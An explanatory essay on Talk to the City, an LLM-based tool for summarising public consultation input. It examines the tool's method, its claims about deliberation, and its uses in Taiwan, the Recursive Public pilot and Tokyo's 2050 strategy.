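# Talk to the City: the AI Objectives Institute's tool for summarising public input, and its claims about deliberation

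## What is Talk to the City, and what does its maker claim for it?

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that turns many written comments, survey answers or interview transcripts into one report. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, sort and write prose. The model divides the material into topics and subtopics, and under each it lists short statements of opinion, called claims, alongside the participants' own words. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research and development lab, makes the tool. The institute's *Process Card* (2024), a short technical profile, lists the intended users as leaders of trade unions, government agencies and other bodies that answer to members, as well as self-governing organisations.

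One of the institute's examples is a union that asks its members what would most improve their workplace. A union official, called the "report creator", uploads the answers, edits the instructions to the model if necessary, and publishes the result. Processing about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually costs less than $10. The institute recommends the tool when people don't know, or don't agree, which topics matter most, and when leaders would rather not steer the answers by asking a narrow question. It is not meant for formal votes that need identity checks.

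### The institute and its strategy

The late Peter Eckersley, a pioneer of internet security, founded the AI Objectives Institute to help people thrive in a world of very capable AI. In an introductory forum post, the institute describes its strategy as "differential technological development", which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that protect people, or help them govern, come before those that endanger them. The institute likes this approach partly because it works without an accurate forecast of what AI will do, and partly because a small lab can pursue it without fighting the commercial incentives that drive larger ones. The institute also rules out research on scaling up the capabilities of the models it uses.

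The institute counts Talk to the City, a tool for reading survey answers, as protection against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe). It regards a failure to deal with that risk as a failure of people to coordinate, so it expects better public deliberation to lower the risk. Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, hear others and may change their minds. The institute compares humanity to a team in an escape room that is short of time and has to keep talking while it solves the puzzles.

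The image is good, but the institute states the link between deliberation and catastrophe as an expectation and gives little argument for it. At least one funder found the general approach worth backing. In *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), the Future of Life Institute recommended $500,000 for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, another AI Objectives Institute project.

### The argument, step by step

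Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, give a fuller version of the case. Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie both belonged to the team that built the tool. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Large opinion polls reach many people but ask narrow questions, often with leading wording. Focus groups let people speak at length but stay small.
2. The obstacle is labour, because a team of human analysts can read only so much free text.
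3. Language models can read and sort that text far faster and more cheaply, so a consultation can be both large and open-ended.
4. Leaders and members who read the results understand better what their group thinks and why.
5. Groups that understand themselves govern better, and AI is one of the things they will have to govern. Improvements in AI meanwhile improve the tools. Turan and McKenzie call this loop a "virtuous circle".

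The description of polls and focus groups is an empirical claim, and broadly right. A pollster can add an open question to a large survey, but somebody then has to read and code the answers, which brings back the labour problem. The claim about speed and price is also empirical, and the $10 figure makes it easy to believe. The institute treated the quality of a model's reading as an open question. One of the research questions on the tool's product page, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, is whether current models are reliable enough to help at all.

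The AI Objectives Institute's process card lists better understanding as an effect of Talk to the City: report creators grasp the broad trends, participants see how their views compare with their peers', and both see possible ways to resolve a disagreement. A well-organised report makes these claims plausible, but only evidence of what readers understand could show that they are true.

The virtuous circle is a hope that Turan had already explored with Andrew Konya, of the consultation company Remesh, and others. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that AI and the systems for steering it might improve each other, but calls such proposals "sketches of solutions, or even hypotheses".

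Sampling matters at least as much as any of the five steps. Ten thousand volunteered comments can't represent a country the way a poll of a thousand randomly chosen people can, however carefully a model summarises them. The process card lists among its assumptions that report creators can reliably survey a representative sample. The language model removes the bottleneck in analysis, but recruiting that sample is as hard as before.

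The other condition is that somebody in power acts on the report. On its product page, the institute says it hopes that faster and more inclusive consultation could help democracies escape a "spiral of declining trust". That might happen, but Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate plenty of engagement without giving people real influence, unless institutions commit to providing it. They draw on the Obama administration and Singapore in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. People who have answered several consultations and seen nothing change have less reason to trust the next one.

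### Polis and the Taiwanese precedent

Turan and McKenzie point out that online consultation has already been done at scale. Their main precedent is Polis, an online survey tool in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which win support across them.

Polis is best known for its use by vTaiwan, a volunteer-run process that began in 2014 and brought citizens, officials and interested parties together to discuss digital policy. TIME's *Audrey Tang*, a profile of Taiwan's then digital minister, dates vTaiwan's most notable consultation, on regulating ride-hailing services such as Uber, to 2015. The organisers consulted taxi drivers and frequent passengers, among others, and used Polis to map their opinions and look for common ground. Turan and McKenzie credit the polling to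 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, but it was the work of the volunteers and the officials who worked with them, as the ministry dates only from August 2022.

Turan and McKenzie also cite Remesh, a similar tool in which a moderator sets the questions. They credit a 2020 consultation in Libya with producing a ceasefire agreement within a week. Because ceasefires have many causes, vTaiwan is a more reliable precedent.

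Polis handles reasons poorly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that such platforms work mainly from voting patterns and have little capacity to process what people write. Two people may agree with the same statement for incompatible reasons, and their votes will look identical. Turan also complained, in a meeting with Tang that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed as *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, that Polis is "incredibly path dependent", so that the early statements more or less settle the conclusions.

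Talk to the City is meant to capture people's reasons, so it accepts longer and messier material than Polis does. But someone who fills in a survey for it may not respond to other participants at all, whereas Polis participants at least see what others wrote and vote on it.

### From simulated speakers to quoted claims

The more ambitious 2023 version grouped the responses into distinct viewpoints and gave each viewpoint a chatbot, so that a user could question a simulated speaker for, say, the people most worried about housing. The AI Objectives Institute presented the result as a simulation of a citizens' assembly. That was a large claim, because in a real assembly, as Konya and colleagues describe it, around a hundred people chosen by lottery spend five to thirty days learning about an issue, questioning experts, arguing and drafting recommendations.

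Turan told Tang that the chatbots worked by placing everything in a cluster into the model's context and letting the user talk to it. Turan said the AI would "probably not" represent the community accurately, and thought the feature had more promise as a research tool for finding points of disagreement. Turan also said that users didn't know what to ask the chatbots or why they would ask anything, whereas people sitting next to each other would just have talked.

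In a set of interviews from Michigan, Turan's team found several "cruxes", the specific points on which a disagreement depends, and put the people who disagreed in touch with one another. Turan called the result "amazing". This is a developer's anecdote about a handful of people, but I give it some weight because a developer has little motive to report that an introduction worked better than the software.

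Turan's colleagues also advised against using the phrase "in silico deliberation" in public, because many people fear that AI will replace human discussion. Some critics share that fear. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object on principle to AI simulations that replace citizens' participation with an algorithm's version of their voices.

Later versions gave more prominence to quoted claims. Turan and McKenzie argue that a summary is most transparent when readers can go straight from it to the statements behind it. Readers who doubt a claim can look at the quotation, whereas a chatbot's answer gives them little to check. Turan and McKenzie still planned to use a chatbot, but it would interview participants rather than speak for them, asking follow-up questions to draw out fuller views. It was still in development in 2024.

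Shu Yang Lin, who has worked with the institute on Talk to the City, wants technology to enrich contact between people and do more than generate extra words. Lin's 2024 speaker profile from the conference organiser PublicSpaces lists translation, topic clustering and "bridge-based ranking" (which favours comments that appeal across divided groups) as ways to help people understand each other. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, also want technology to enhance the personal side of deliberation without replacing it.

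By that standard, the simulated assembly replaced too much. Quoted claims are better but don't fully solve the problem, because the model still determines the headings and which opinions count as the same.

### Is summarising opinions a way of deliberating?

The central objection to describing Talk to the City as a tool for deliberation is that a report can be faithful to every comment without involving any discussion. Deliberative democrats hold that collective decisions draw their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, and that adding up preferences is not enough (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to the Foresight Institute's *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, a summary of a talk, McKenzie similarly argued that people need to discuss their reasons and uncover the values underneath, because preferences shift and votes can combine them badly.

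Konya and colleagues' definitions make the objection more exact. An individual deliberates by weighing options before a decision. Deliberation becomes collective when several people face a shared decision and their views can change through discussion with each other. In their account, participants express perspectives, take in and judge other people's, absorb outside knowledge, and read "distillations", which are summaries of what the group or part of it thinks. In these terms, Talk to the City produces distillations, which contribute to deliberation if participants read them, reconsider and speak again.

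In the same paper, Konya and colleagues explain that summaries are useful because the back-and-forth of deliberation tends to "grind to a halt" as numbers grow. Ten people can hear each other out, but if four hundred people each write a paragraph that takes half a minute to read, each participant needs more than three hours to read all the others once, before replying to anybody.

James Fishkin's Deliberative Polling deals with scale differently. Organisers poll a random sample, bring participants together for a weekend of briefing and moderated discussion, and then poll them again to measure how their opinions changed. In the conversation with Tang, Turan recalled that Fishkin's group at Stanford had long resisted collecting snippets of opinion from people who could not all talk to each other. The same objection applies to a single Talk to the City report, which records what people thought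 when they answered, with no second measurement to show whether anyone reconsidered.

The institute concedes most of this. In its process card, it acknowledges that the process lacks the feedback loops of dialogue that might bring a population to common ground, and that automated analysis "can't replace human discussions". The card lists the missing loops among limitations "expected by design". But in a transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations, a speaker for the institute says that the team hasn't *yet* built a loop that helps an ongoing conversation evolve, which sounds more like unfinished work than a design choice. Tang said more bluntly in the meeting with Turan that the tool would be "just a glorified focus group" without the ability to find cruxes, or even to bridge them.

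The institute replies that analysis can improve the information that groups and their leaders bring to the discussions they do have. Turan and McKenzie add that a model is fast enough to summarise a debate while it is still going on, so the summary can inform the next round. In Tang's sketch of how this might work, a community records its conversation, and the next day its members see a summary of their main divisions and some positions they could all live with. They correct the summary, as they might correct a human facilitator, and continue the discussion.

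DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026) raises a difficulty for this reply. Claudia Chwalisz and three co-authors think that carefully designed AI can strengthen deliberation, but that the efficiencies that make AI attractive may undermine deliberation's purpose. If members of a forty-person union branch learn about each other by listening, a report that lets them skip the listening could leave them worse off. This worry is much weaker for a consultation of several thousand people, where the realistic alternative is that a few officials skim the comments and nobody else reads them.

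For large groups, then, the reply is reasonable, but only if a discussion follows the report. The process card's sequence ends with publication. In the Taiwanese workshops that Turan and McKenzie describe, the summary came after the participants had finished talking. But in their case study of the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, a proposal that splits the members' vote goes back to an expert committee for revision and then to a second vote. That full process had not launched when they wrote, and none of their cases compares a group that discussed an issue with the report to one that discussed it without.

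## How does it turn thousands of comments into a report?

Two different programs have been called Talk to the City. In the one the institute now maintains, a language model does nearly all the work, drafting a list of topics and then filing people's claims under them. An older version, called "scatter", turns each statement into numbers, groups statements whose numbers are close, and plots them as a map of dots. Japan adopted scatter, so evidence about Japanese reports doesn't automatically apply to the current tool, or vice versa.

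### From spreadsheet to topic tree

The language-model version starts from a CSV file, a plain spreadsheet with one comment per row. Each row has an id, the participant's name and the comment, according to the AI Objectives Institute's README (the instructions published with the code). A row from a video interview can also include a link and a timestamp. Recordings must first be transcribed, which Turan and McKenzie did with OpenAI's Whisper.

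Here is an invented example. A council asks bus passengers what it should improve and gets six comments:

| id | Participant | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The 14 is late most mornings. |
| 2 | Ben | You can't count on the 14, it never comes on time. |
| 3 | Chloe | The 14 is always late, and the last bus home leaves too early. |
| 4 | Dev | I finish work at eleven and there's no bus by then. |
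| 5 | Ella | Fares are too high for a family. |
| 6 | Farid | Tickets cost too much, students should get a discount, and the app keeps crashing. |

The model first receives the full text of every comment and returns a list of topics and subtopics. For the bus survey, it might propose "Service", divided into "Punctuality" and "Evening buses", and "Fares and tickets", divided into "Prices" and "Ticket app". Because the model reads all the comments at once, the amount of text it can accept limits the size of a consultation. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the models Turan and McKenzie used, could take in about 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under a thousand comments of a hundred words each. Newer models accept more.

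Next, the program goes back through the comments and sends each one to the model with the topic list. The model writes out the claims it finds, assigns each to a subtopic and attaches the words it came from. Ana, Ben, Dev and Ella supply one claim each, Chloe supplies two and Farid three, for a total of nine. The topic list already exists, so the model has to put any claim the list doesn't cover under a heading that doesn't fit or leave it out.

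The model then compares the claims within each subtopic and merges equivalent ones, keeping all the quotes. Three passengers said the 14 runs late, so their claims become one. Ella and Farid both think fares are too high, but the merged claim loses Ella's point about families. Chloe and Dev's claims may or may not be merged, because an early last bus and no bus at eleven are nearly the same complaint. If the model merges them too, five claims remain.

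Finally, the program sorts the topics by their number of claims and publishes the report:

- Fares and tickets (3 claims, 2 people)
  - Prices
    - Fares are too high (Ella, Farid)
    - Students should get a discount (Farid)
  - Ticket app
    - The app keeps crashing (Farid)
- Service (2 claims, 4 people)
  - Punctuality
    - The 14 often runs late (Ana, Ben, Chloe)
  - Evening buses
    - Buses should run later in the evening (Chloe, Dev)

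Fares come first, although twice as many passengers complained about the service. This is partly because Farid is talkative, but merging matters as much. Before merging, "Service" led by five claims to four. If the program counts claims after merging, as the order of Turan and McKenzie's steps implies, agreement moves a topic down the report, because one person with three complaints adds three times as many claims as three people who share one complaint. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, a write-up of an extension to the tool, describes sorting by frequency as "prioritizing the most commonly shared ideas", but in the bus example it puts the topic that fewer passengers raised first.

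The respondents discussing each topic are a better guide to how widely people share a concern than the claims alone, and the AI Objectives Institute's process card lists them among the report's outputs. A sceptical reader could also redo the ranking, because the report's data is available as a JSON file, a structured text format that other programs can read. Counting people only works if the report creator filled in the participants' names or gave each person a code. The name column is optional, and without it nobody can tell whether three comments came from three people.

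Organisations that run their own copy should think about privacy before uploading anything, because the AI Objectives Institute tells them, in a longer version of its README, to make the storage folder readable by anyone. Otherwise the report won't open in a browser.

### Suggesting points of disagreement

A list sorted by frequency doesn't show well what people disagree about, so *Finding cruxes in T3C* introduces an optional stage for this. For each subtopic, the model receives the claims with the participants' names and writes a new statement meant to divide them as evenly as possible. It then places people on the "agree" or "disagree" side and explains why.

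Nobody has voted on the new statement, so the sides are the model's guesses, whereas a Polis map is based on votes that people cast. For bus prices, the model might write "Discounts should go to students before families" and put Farid on one side and Ella on the other, although neither mentioned the other's group.

The prototype used essays about AI by well-known figures. The model put one of them, the researcher Katja Grace, on the wrong side of a question because it had extracted a claim from a list of other people's opinions that she was answering. The write-up traces the error to the original sentence and treats it as a hard case still to solve.

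The prototype also compares the statements in pairs to find "maximum controversy". For each pair, a speaker adds 0 to the score for agreeing or disagreeing with both, 1 for agreeing with only one, and 0.5 if either opinion is unknown. The score reflects how differently speakers respond to the two statements, not how controversial the statements are. If five of ten speakers agree with both statements and five disagree with both, the group is evenly divided but the score is 0. Rewording one of the statements as its opposite would raise the score to 10. Ten speakers who had expressed no opinion on either statement would score 5.

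A high score identifies pairs of statements that divide people along different lines, which could help a facilitator looking for unexpected allies. The prototype's simpler view, which counts the speakers on each side of a single statement, is more useful for finding the biggest disputes.

### The scatter version and its map

Scatter also begins with a language model. Nishio (2024) explained in a lecture that the model (GPT-3.5-turbo by default) rewrites each comment as one or more short statements, guided by a few examples in the prompt. When Nishio tried it on a Japanese government consultation, it extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people.

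The program then converts each statement into an embedding, a numerical vector (list of numbers) that preserves relationships of meaning so that a computer can compare texts (resolveworks, *Navigating Text in High Dimensions*, 2026). "The 14 is late most mornings" and "it never comes on time" share no words but should get similar vectors. Nishio gives the measure of closeness as cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, pictured as arrows from the same point. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

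Embeddings have too many dimensions to draw. In one of Nishio's experiments, each statement became 3,072 numbers. A method called UMAP reduces these to two, so that every statement becomes a dot on a flat map. It is designed to keep statements with similar embeddings close together. Nishio, in *Q&A in the context of UMAP visibility for the 2022 Upper House*, compares this to pressing a rubber membrane onto an object to capture its shape. Because the membrane bends, the map's axes have no meaning, and a dot's height on the map doesn't measure anything.

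The program still has to group the dots. Scatter uses a software package called BERTopic, whose *Clustering* page names HDBSCAN as the usual method. HDBSCAN finds places where points crowd together and can leave other points unclustered as "noise", as umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* demonstrates. But scatter reports have no unclustered points. Nishio (2024), in *pTTTC2024-11-12*, describes the standard tool as trying to put every opinion into a cluster, so the final groups can't come directly from HDBSCAN. They appear to come from spectral clustering, which divides all the points into a number of groups fixed in advance.

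The choice of clustering method makes a large difference. When Nishio ran HDBSCAN, a density clustering method, on 7,574 statements from a Japanese election project, it found 79 tight clusters that contained only 739 of the statements, or 9.8%. Density clustering finds small groups of people who are clearly making the same point, but it left out about nine in ten opinions here. Forced clustering includes every statement, though some of its groups mix unrelated subjects. Nishio thinks each method has its uses, and writes in *public information AI* (2025) that a Japanese successor to the tool has since added a way to extract dense clusters.

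Once the comments are grouped, scatter picks out words that are common in one group and rare in the others, and a language model writes a commentary on each group. Scatter doesn't merge duplicates, so Ana, Ben and Chloe's comments would remain three dots close together. A widely shared complaint therefore looks bigger on the map, whereas the language-model version would reduce it to one line.

The dots on the map can also mislead. *TTTC's "detached island cluster" issue*, by Nishio, traces small, remote islands on some maps to the examples in the prompt. These islands contained repeated copies of the examples. Nishio guesses that the model sometimes returned an example when it could extract nothing from a comment, and that UMAP then treated the near-identical statements as a dense cluster. Someone reading the map would have mistaken the cluster for a faction.

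Nishio likens scatter to the KJ method, the anthropologist Jiro Kawakita's technique for organising paper notes. Kawakita objected to sorting notes into preconceived categories and wanted people to build groups by joining related notes. Scatter works roughly that way. The language-model version is closer to what Kawakita disliked because it sets the headings before extracting any claims, though it does draw those headings from the comments.

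Japanese users knew about the language-model version but stayed with scatter. Nishio tested Turbo, an edition of the language-model version that lets users assemble the stages like building blocks, and in *prev Talk to the City Try* called its algorithm "completely different" from the one they were using. Nishio also struggled to change the number of topics because the settings box ran off the edge of the screen.

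### What the report creator decides

The council's choice of question, made before any software runs, influences the report most. If it had asked how to make its buses more punctual, Farid would probably never have mentioned the app, and no prompt could have recovered the missing comment.

After that, the report creator can edit separate instructions for drafting topics, extracting claims and merging duplicates. The institute's process card lists the settings that have proved most useful: the number of topics and subtopics, suggested themes for the main topics, the length of quotations, and how aggressively the model merges duplicates. Each of these affects the report's substance. In the bus example, a more cautious merge would keep Chloe's and Dev's claims separate and leave the two topics tied at three claims each. When Turan and McKenzie tested the tool with the Mina Foundation, the quotations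 were often too short to show the reasoning behind a claim.

Choosing the number of topics involves a trade-off. For a set of Taiwanese workshops on AI, Turan and McKenzie allowed up to ten subtopics per topic, and the model used all ten, which made the report thorough but hard to skim. A lower limit gives a shorter report but encourages conflation, in which the model merges related but different ideas. Turan and McKenzie advise report creators to generate a first list and then tell the model which topics to merge or rephrase. In early versions of the Taiwanese report, most topic titles contained the term "AI", which added little because the whole report was about AI.

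This advice is in tension with another of their arguments. Turan and McKenzie recommend language models to self-governing organisations as relatively objective analysts, since a model has no stake in the result and no member gains influence by doing the summarising. But the person who revises the topic list may well have a stake. A transport official who wants to avoid discussing late buses could suggest "Fares" and "Technology" as the main themes without altering any quotations. Publishing the prompts and the first draft of the topic list with the report would make such steering much easier to spot.

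Readers have also had some influence over reports. The *tttc-turbo documentation* for Talk to the City Turbo describes a button for marking a claim as inaccurate, miscategorised or not part of the dataset. Only the last option worked at the time. It removed the claim the next time the report loaded, which gave casual visitors a lot of power over the report.

### Cost, licence and current state

The institute's $10 figure dates from May 2024 and assumes GPT-4. At that rate, a consultation with 5,000 responses would have cost up to $500. Model prices have fallen steeply since, so the same job should now be cheaper, but the September 2025 README gives no new figure and names no default model. According to the longer README, users must supply their own key for a paid OpenAI or Anthropic account, so they pay the provider's prices, and a run takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, depending on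 file size.

The code for scatter is in an older repository that the AI Objectives Institute last updated in August 2024, according to a listing from later that year. The code is licensed under the AGPL-3.0, which lets anyone use and change the software but requires those who offer a modified version over a network to share their source code with its users. That suited the Japanese developers, who built on it publicly.

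The current version has its own repository, which began as an experiment in writing everything in JavaScript. By September 2025, the project had added a separate Python server to handle calls to the language model, and the institute was offering the tool as a hosted web service, so people could create reports without installing it. The repository had eleven contributors and no numbered releases. Two reports made a few months apart may therefore have been produced by different code, and anyone comparing them needs to know each report's date, model and prompts.

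## Where has it been used, and what came of it?

The clearest sign that Talk to the City has influenced a government comes from Tokyo. In late 2024 the metropolitan government asked people what they wanted the city to be like in the 2050s, analysed 27,915 replies with AI, and revised the categories of its long-term strategy. Most other uses produced a report but led to no known decision.

Accounts of the tool's spread often fail to distinguish between a government running it on a consultation, the institute running it on data a government has published, and other developers building on the code. Taiwan is usually the first example, but its government was less involved than these accounts suggest.

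### Taiwan

In the summer of 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public about generative AI. Its *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* records that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on the ministry's Polis site by 1 August. A research centre at National Chengchi University then ran workshops in Taipei and Tainan for 95 people in total. Participants watched a short play in which an office worker enters an AI-made picture in a photo competition, then discussed six themes at separate tables, first the problems and then possible policies.

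The institute used the ministry's open data to make an interactive report, which the ministry placed under the online results. The report gave readers another way to browse the online comments. Talk to the City didn't run the consultation, and facilitators summarised the workshop discussions themselves.

In a speech, Tang said the organisers had invited people who raised good points online to spend a day together. But the ministry reported that most participants were volunteers who had contributed to its Ideathon, an ideas competition, while the rest were invited experts. Over 60% worked in digital technology or design.

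The Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged that the civil service would have to carry out any proposals, that participants would struggle to follow what became of them, and that nobody could guarantee any effect on policy. The most definite use it mentions is modest: one discussion topic was to shape how people submitted entries to the next Ideathon.

The AI Assembly, later that year, was a project of the Taiwan AI Academy, with the ministry as a partner. Its five workshops drew more than 400 participants and produced over 2,000 opinions. Turan and McKenzie describe five stages:

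1. The organisers interviewed experts to settle the questions.
2. They sent participants material to read in advance.
3. Participants met in a format that suited the group. For Web3 (internet services built on blockchains) this was a "fishbowl", in which anyone in the audience can join a small panel.
4. Software transcribed the discussions, and the team and GPT-4 sorted the opinions, starting from five questions based on the expert interviews.
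5. The team published summaries, using Talk to the City, Polis and manual review.

Isabel Hou, who was planning the academy's events, wanted people who had missed a workshop to learn from the report what had happened, so that they could join a continuing discussion online. Hou explained this at a meeting that the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed as *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*.

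The workshops dealt separately with language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, Web3 and education. The report had a heading for each topic and two more, "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society", which drew on several workshops. Turan and McKenzie expect that a human analyst might have kept to the five official topics. They may be right, but they didn't ask an analyst to try, and the two extra headings are so general that almost any long discussion of AI would fill them. The extra headings were still convenient for a reader interested in AI's social effects, who would otherwise have had to search all five topics. Turan and McKenzie also conclude that the tool "ensured that a broader spectrum of voices was heard", but they don't name a decision that drew on the report.

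They list a report on same-sex marriage among the tool's uses in "large-scale policy consultations". But at the transcribed meeting, Hou said that a colleague had comments from an earlier debate on the government's Join platform and planned to test the tool on them. If the report came from that test, it analysed an old debate rather than a live consultation. Two further reports contain no public input. They summarise past interviews with the Kuomintang and Democratic Progressive Party candidates in the 2024 presidential election, and might help a voter compare platforms.

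Audrey Tang is enthusiastic about the tool, saying that senior researchers used to take about a month to find the groups of opinion, the points of division and some possible bridging statements, and that AI could now do it all automatically. In the same remarks, Tang credited Stanford with the discussion stage and Talk to the City with the analysis afterwards. The setting was probably the March 2024 event described in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, where 450 people discussed how large online platforms should protect information integrity.

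The saving in time is believable, but Tang wasn't an outside judge. As minister, Tang worked with the institute, discussed its development priorities and helped write a prompt for an AI mediator. The transcribed meeting also shows that Tang wanted something other than a faithful summary. When Turan warned that people would disown what a chatbot said on their behalf, Tang replied that "this bug is actually a feature". Tang thought helping opposing sides understand each other necessarily involves some misrepresentation, because a paraphrase the speaker can barely accept may be the one that makes sense to the other side.

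Softening what people said is reasonable in mediation if both sides are present and can reject the wording, but it is a poor way to report a consultation because an official who reads the softened version cannot tell how strongly people felt.

### Recursive Public

The institute had a fuller part in Recursive Public, a 2023 pilot with vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British think tank. OpenAI funded it as one of ten projects on democratic input to AI. The results of each discussion were meant to feed into other discussions and into decisions, since AI changes too fast for a single consultation to settle much. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) lists an international cohort of 528 people, a youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212. It also reports that more than 700 people took part in the online consultations, so the cohort totals may include people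 who signed up and did nothing further.

The international cohort used Polis to propose and vote on priorities for governing AI. Of its 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement and 171 reached 90%. The other two cohorts considered the narrower question of whether an AI system should change its answers about matters such as women's rights to suit local law and culture. Only 2 of the youth cohort's 51 statements reached 70%, compared with 43 of the Taiwan cohort's 75.

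Devine and colleagues infer that people may agree on broad questions but disagree when they face specific decisions. This is plausible, as hardly anyone will vote against educating the public about AI's limitations (77 people agreed and 3 disagreed). But different people answered the two questions, and the youth figure makes that cohort look more divided than it was. More than 70% of voters, excluding those who passed, took the same side on three of the four statements chosen to illustrate the cohort's divisions. For example, 207 people opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, and 55 supported it.

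Talk to the City mapped the international cohort's priorities. Polis's groups of voters were less distinct because the team had let people raise any priority instead of asking a narrow question. The scatter version of Talk to the City grouped the statements by meaning instead, into nine clusters such as digital rights, conservation and geopolitics. Analysts wrote the final descriptions by hand, partly because the tool had given two environmental clusters nearly the same name.

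The team reported agreement on digital rights and much more division on geopolitics. However, it mapped only the 250 of 389 statements that had more than five votes and over 75% of voters giving the same answer, which excluded the most divisive statements. A "divisive" cluster on this map seems to be one in which fewer statements passed a stricter test of 90% agreement, so voters may still have agreed about most of it.

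The participants were also an unusual group. The organisers recruited through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including that of Effective Altruism London. In the international cohort, 52% came from the UK, about half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men. Devine and colleagues defend this as vTaiwan's "voices in the room" approach, which tries to include everyone with a stake rather than a representative sample of the population. This is a sensible way to collect issues, but OpenAI can't use the percentages to infer what the public thinks.

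Some accounts count Recursive Public as a Taiwanese use of the tool because vTaiwan took part, but Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan told the meeting with Tang that the report for OpenAI used the international data. Only the Taiwanese cohort met face to face. About 40 people attended, and 36 more participants added opinions online afterwards.

The team passed its results to OpenAI, which had not agreed to settle any particular question this way. Devine and colleagues call AI governance a matter of "politics and power" and say that future deliberations must be clearly connected to outcomes participants care about. They suggest building the next pilot around one concrete decision by a company.

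### Japan: from a map of comments to Tokyo's strategy

In Japan, the tool spread through people outside government. Nishio tried scatter on public comments from a government consultation about copyright and published the map in May 2024. The map was one engineer's reading of the comments and had no official standing. Nishio complained that people who looked at it had nowhere to discuss it.

That summer Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo without a party. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that he won more than 150,000 votes and came fifth of 56 candidates. An AI avatar answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream, and anyone could propose changes to the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers edit code together. The campaign accepted 87 changes and added one of them, public funding for a vaccine to protect babies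 against the respiratory virus RSV, within a day.

People often cite this campaign as an early success for Talk to the City in Japan, but the changes that Schneier and Sanders trace came through GitHub. There, people could propose specific wording and see whether Anno accepted it, something they can't see on a map of opinions.

After Yuriko Koike won the election, Anno advised on her consultation about the 2050s. People could reply by post, email or online form, or on X with one of two hashtags. The consultation had received 11,388 opinions after three weeks, and its deadline was extended to 20 December, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's slides from the governor's press conference (*東京都 知事記者会見*, 2024).

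The government's own account of the analysis, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, credits "AI" without naming a product. Nishio, in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, names Talk to the City among the methods and links to a copy of its code belonging to GovTech Tokyo, the organisation that Anno was advising. This was therefore a government using a version of the tool on its own consultation. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says that it revised its policy categories on the basis of the results:

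| Old category | New categories |
|---|---|
| Children | Children; child-rearing |
| Growth and education | Education; young people |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster prevention; public safety; medical care |

Anno's presentation to a national government panel, *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介*, cited support for young people as an issue officials had overlooked. Anno also said the exercise had brought the government's categories closer to how residents think, since officials had grouped earthquakes and crime together under "safety". Nishio similarly says the government gave tourism its own category because so many comments about it appeared near culture and entertainment.

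This is a real effect, and one to expect from software that groups comments. It is harder to tell whether the comments changed the policies within the categories. The government's document places summaries of opinion beside "related strategies", which shows that they concern the same subject but not that the opinions led to the strategies. Under tourism, for example, some people complained that foreign visitors were crowding the city, but the first strategies listed are to develop tourism further and to promote it at night.

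Anno told the panel that the number of comments had risen a hundredfold and that weeks of manual work now took a day. The first figure fits the response to the government's conventional consultation on the draft strategy in early 2025, which received 261 letters, just under a hundredth of the earlier total. The software made it practical to accept that many replies, but it doesn't explain why so many people replied the first time. Posting with a hashtag was easier than writing a letter, "what should Tokyo be like?" was easier to answer than a draft strategy, and the governor was publicising the exercise.

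One advantage of the letters is that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* divides them into 582 points and prints a response to each. The response to a request for a children's centre in the Tama area, however, was only that the government would bear it in mind. The 27,915 earlier comments mostly reached the public through summaries, which contributors had to search for their own views. Not all contributors were Tokyo residents, because the government counted everyone who wrote in. The government adopted the strategy in March 2025, according to Tsuda University's *2025年候補者アンケート* (2025), a survey of election candidates.

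### Kouchou AI and the move towards interviews

Anno also founded Digital Democracy 2030, a politically neutral project to build open-source tools for public participation. In March 2025 the project released Kouchou AI, whose name combines the Japanese for "broad" and "listen". Nishio explains that it uses part of Talk to the City's code. He says readers can open a large group of opinions to see the smaller groups inside it, and staff who can't program can make a report by uploading a spreadsheet. The developers planned a defence against organised groups that flood a consultation with comments.

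Anno's presentation lists online deliberation and broad listening as separate products. In doing so, Anno in effect concedes Nishio's complaint that people need somewhere other than the copyright map to argue about what it shows.

Local governments have begun to test Kouchou AI. Iwate Prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について* describes a trial on comments from schoolchildren and from a workshop about happiness. The prefecture had already collected both sets, so the trial tested only the analysis. Hiroshima's AI Lab has also worked with the tool, and 江盛, 大島 and colleagues (2025) give it a chapter in *2025 年度 AI ラボ年次報告書*.

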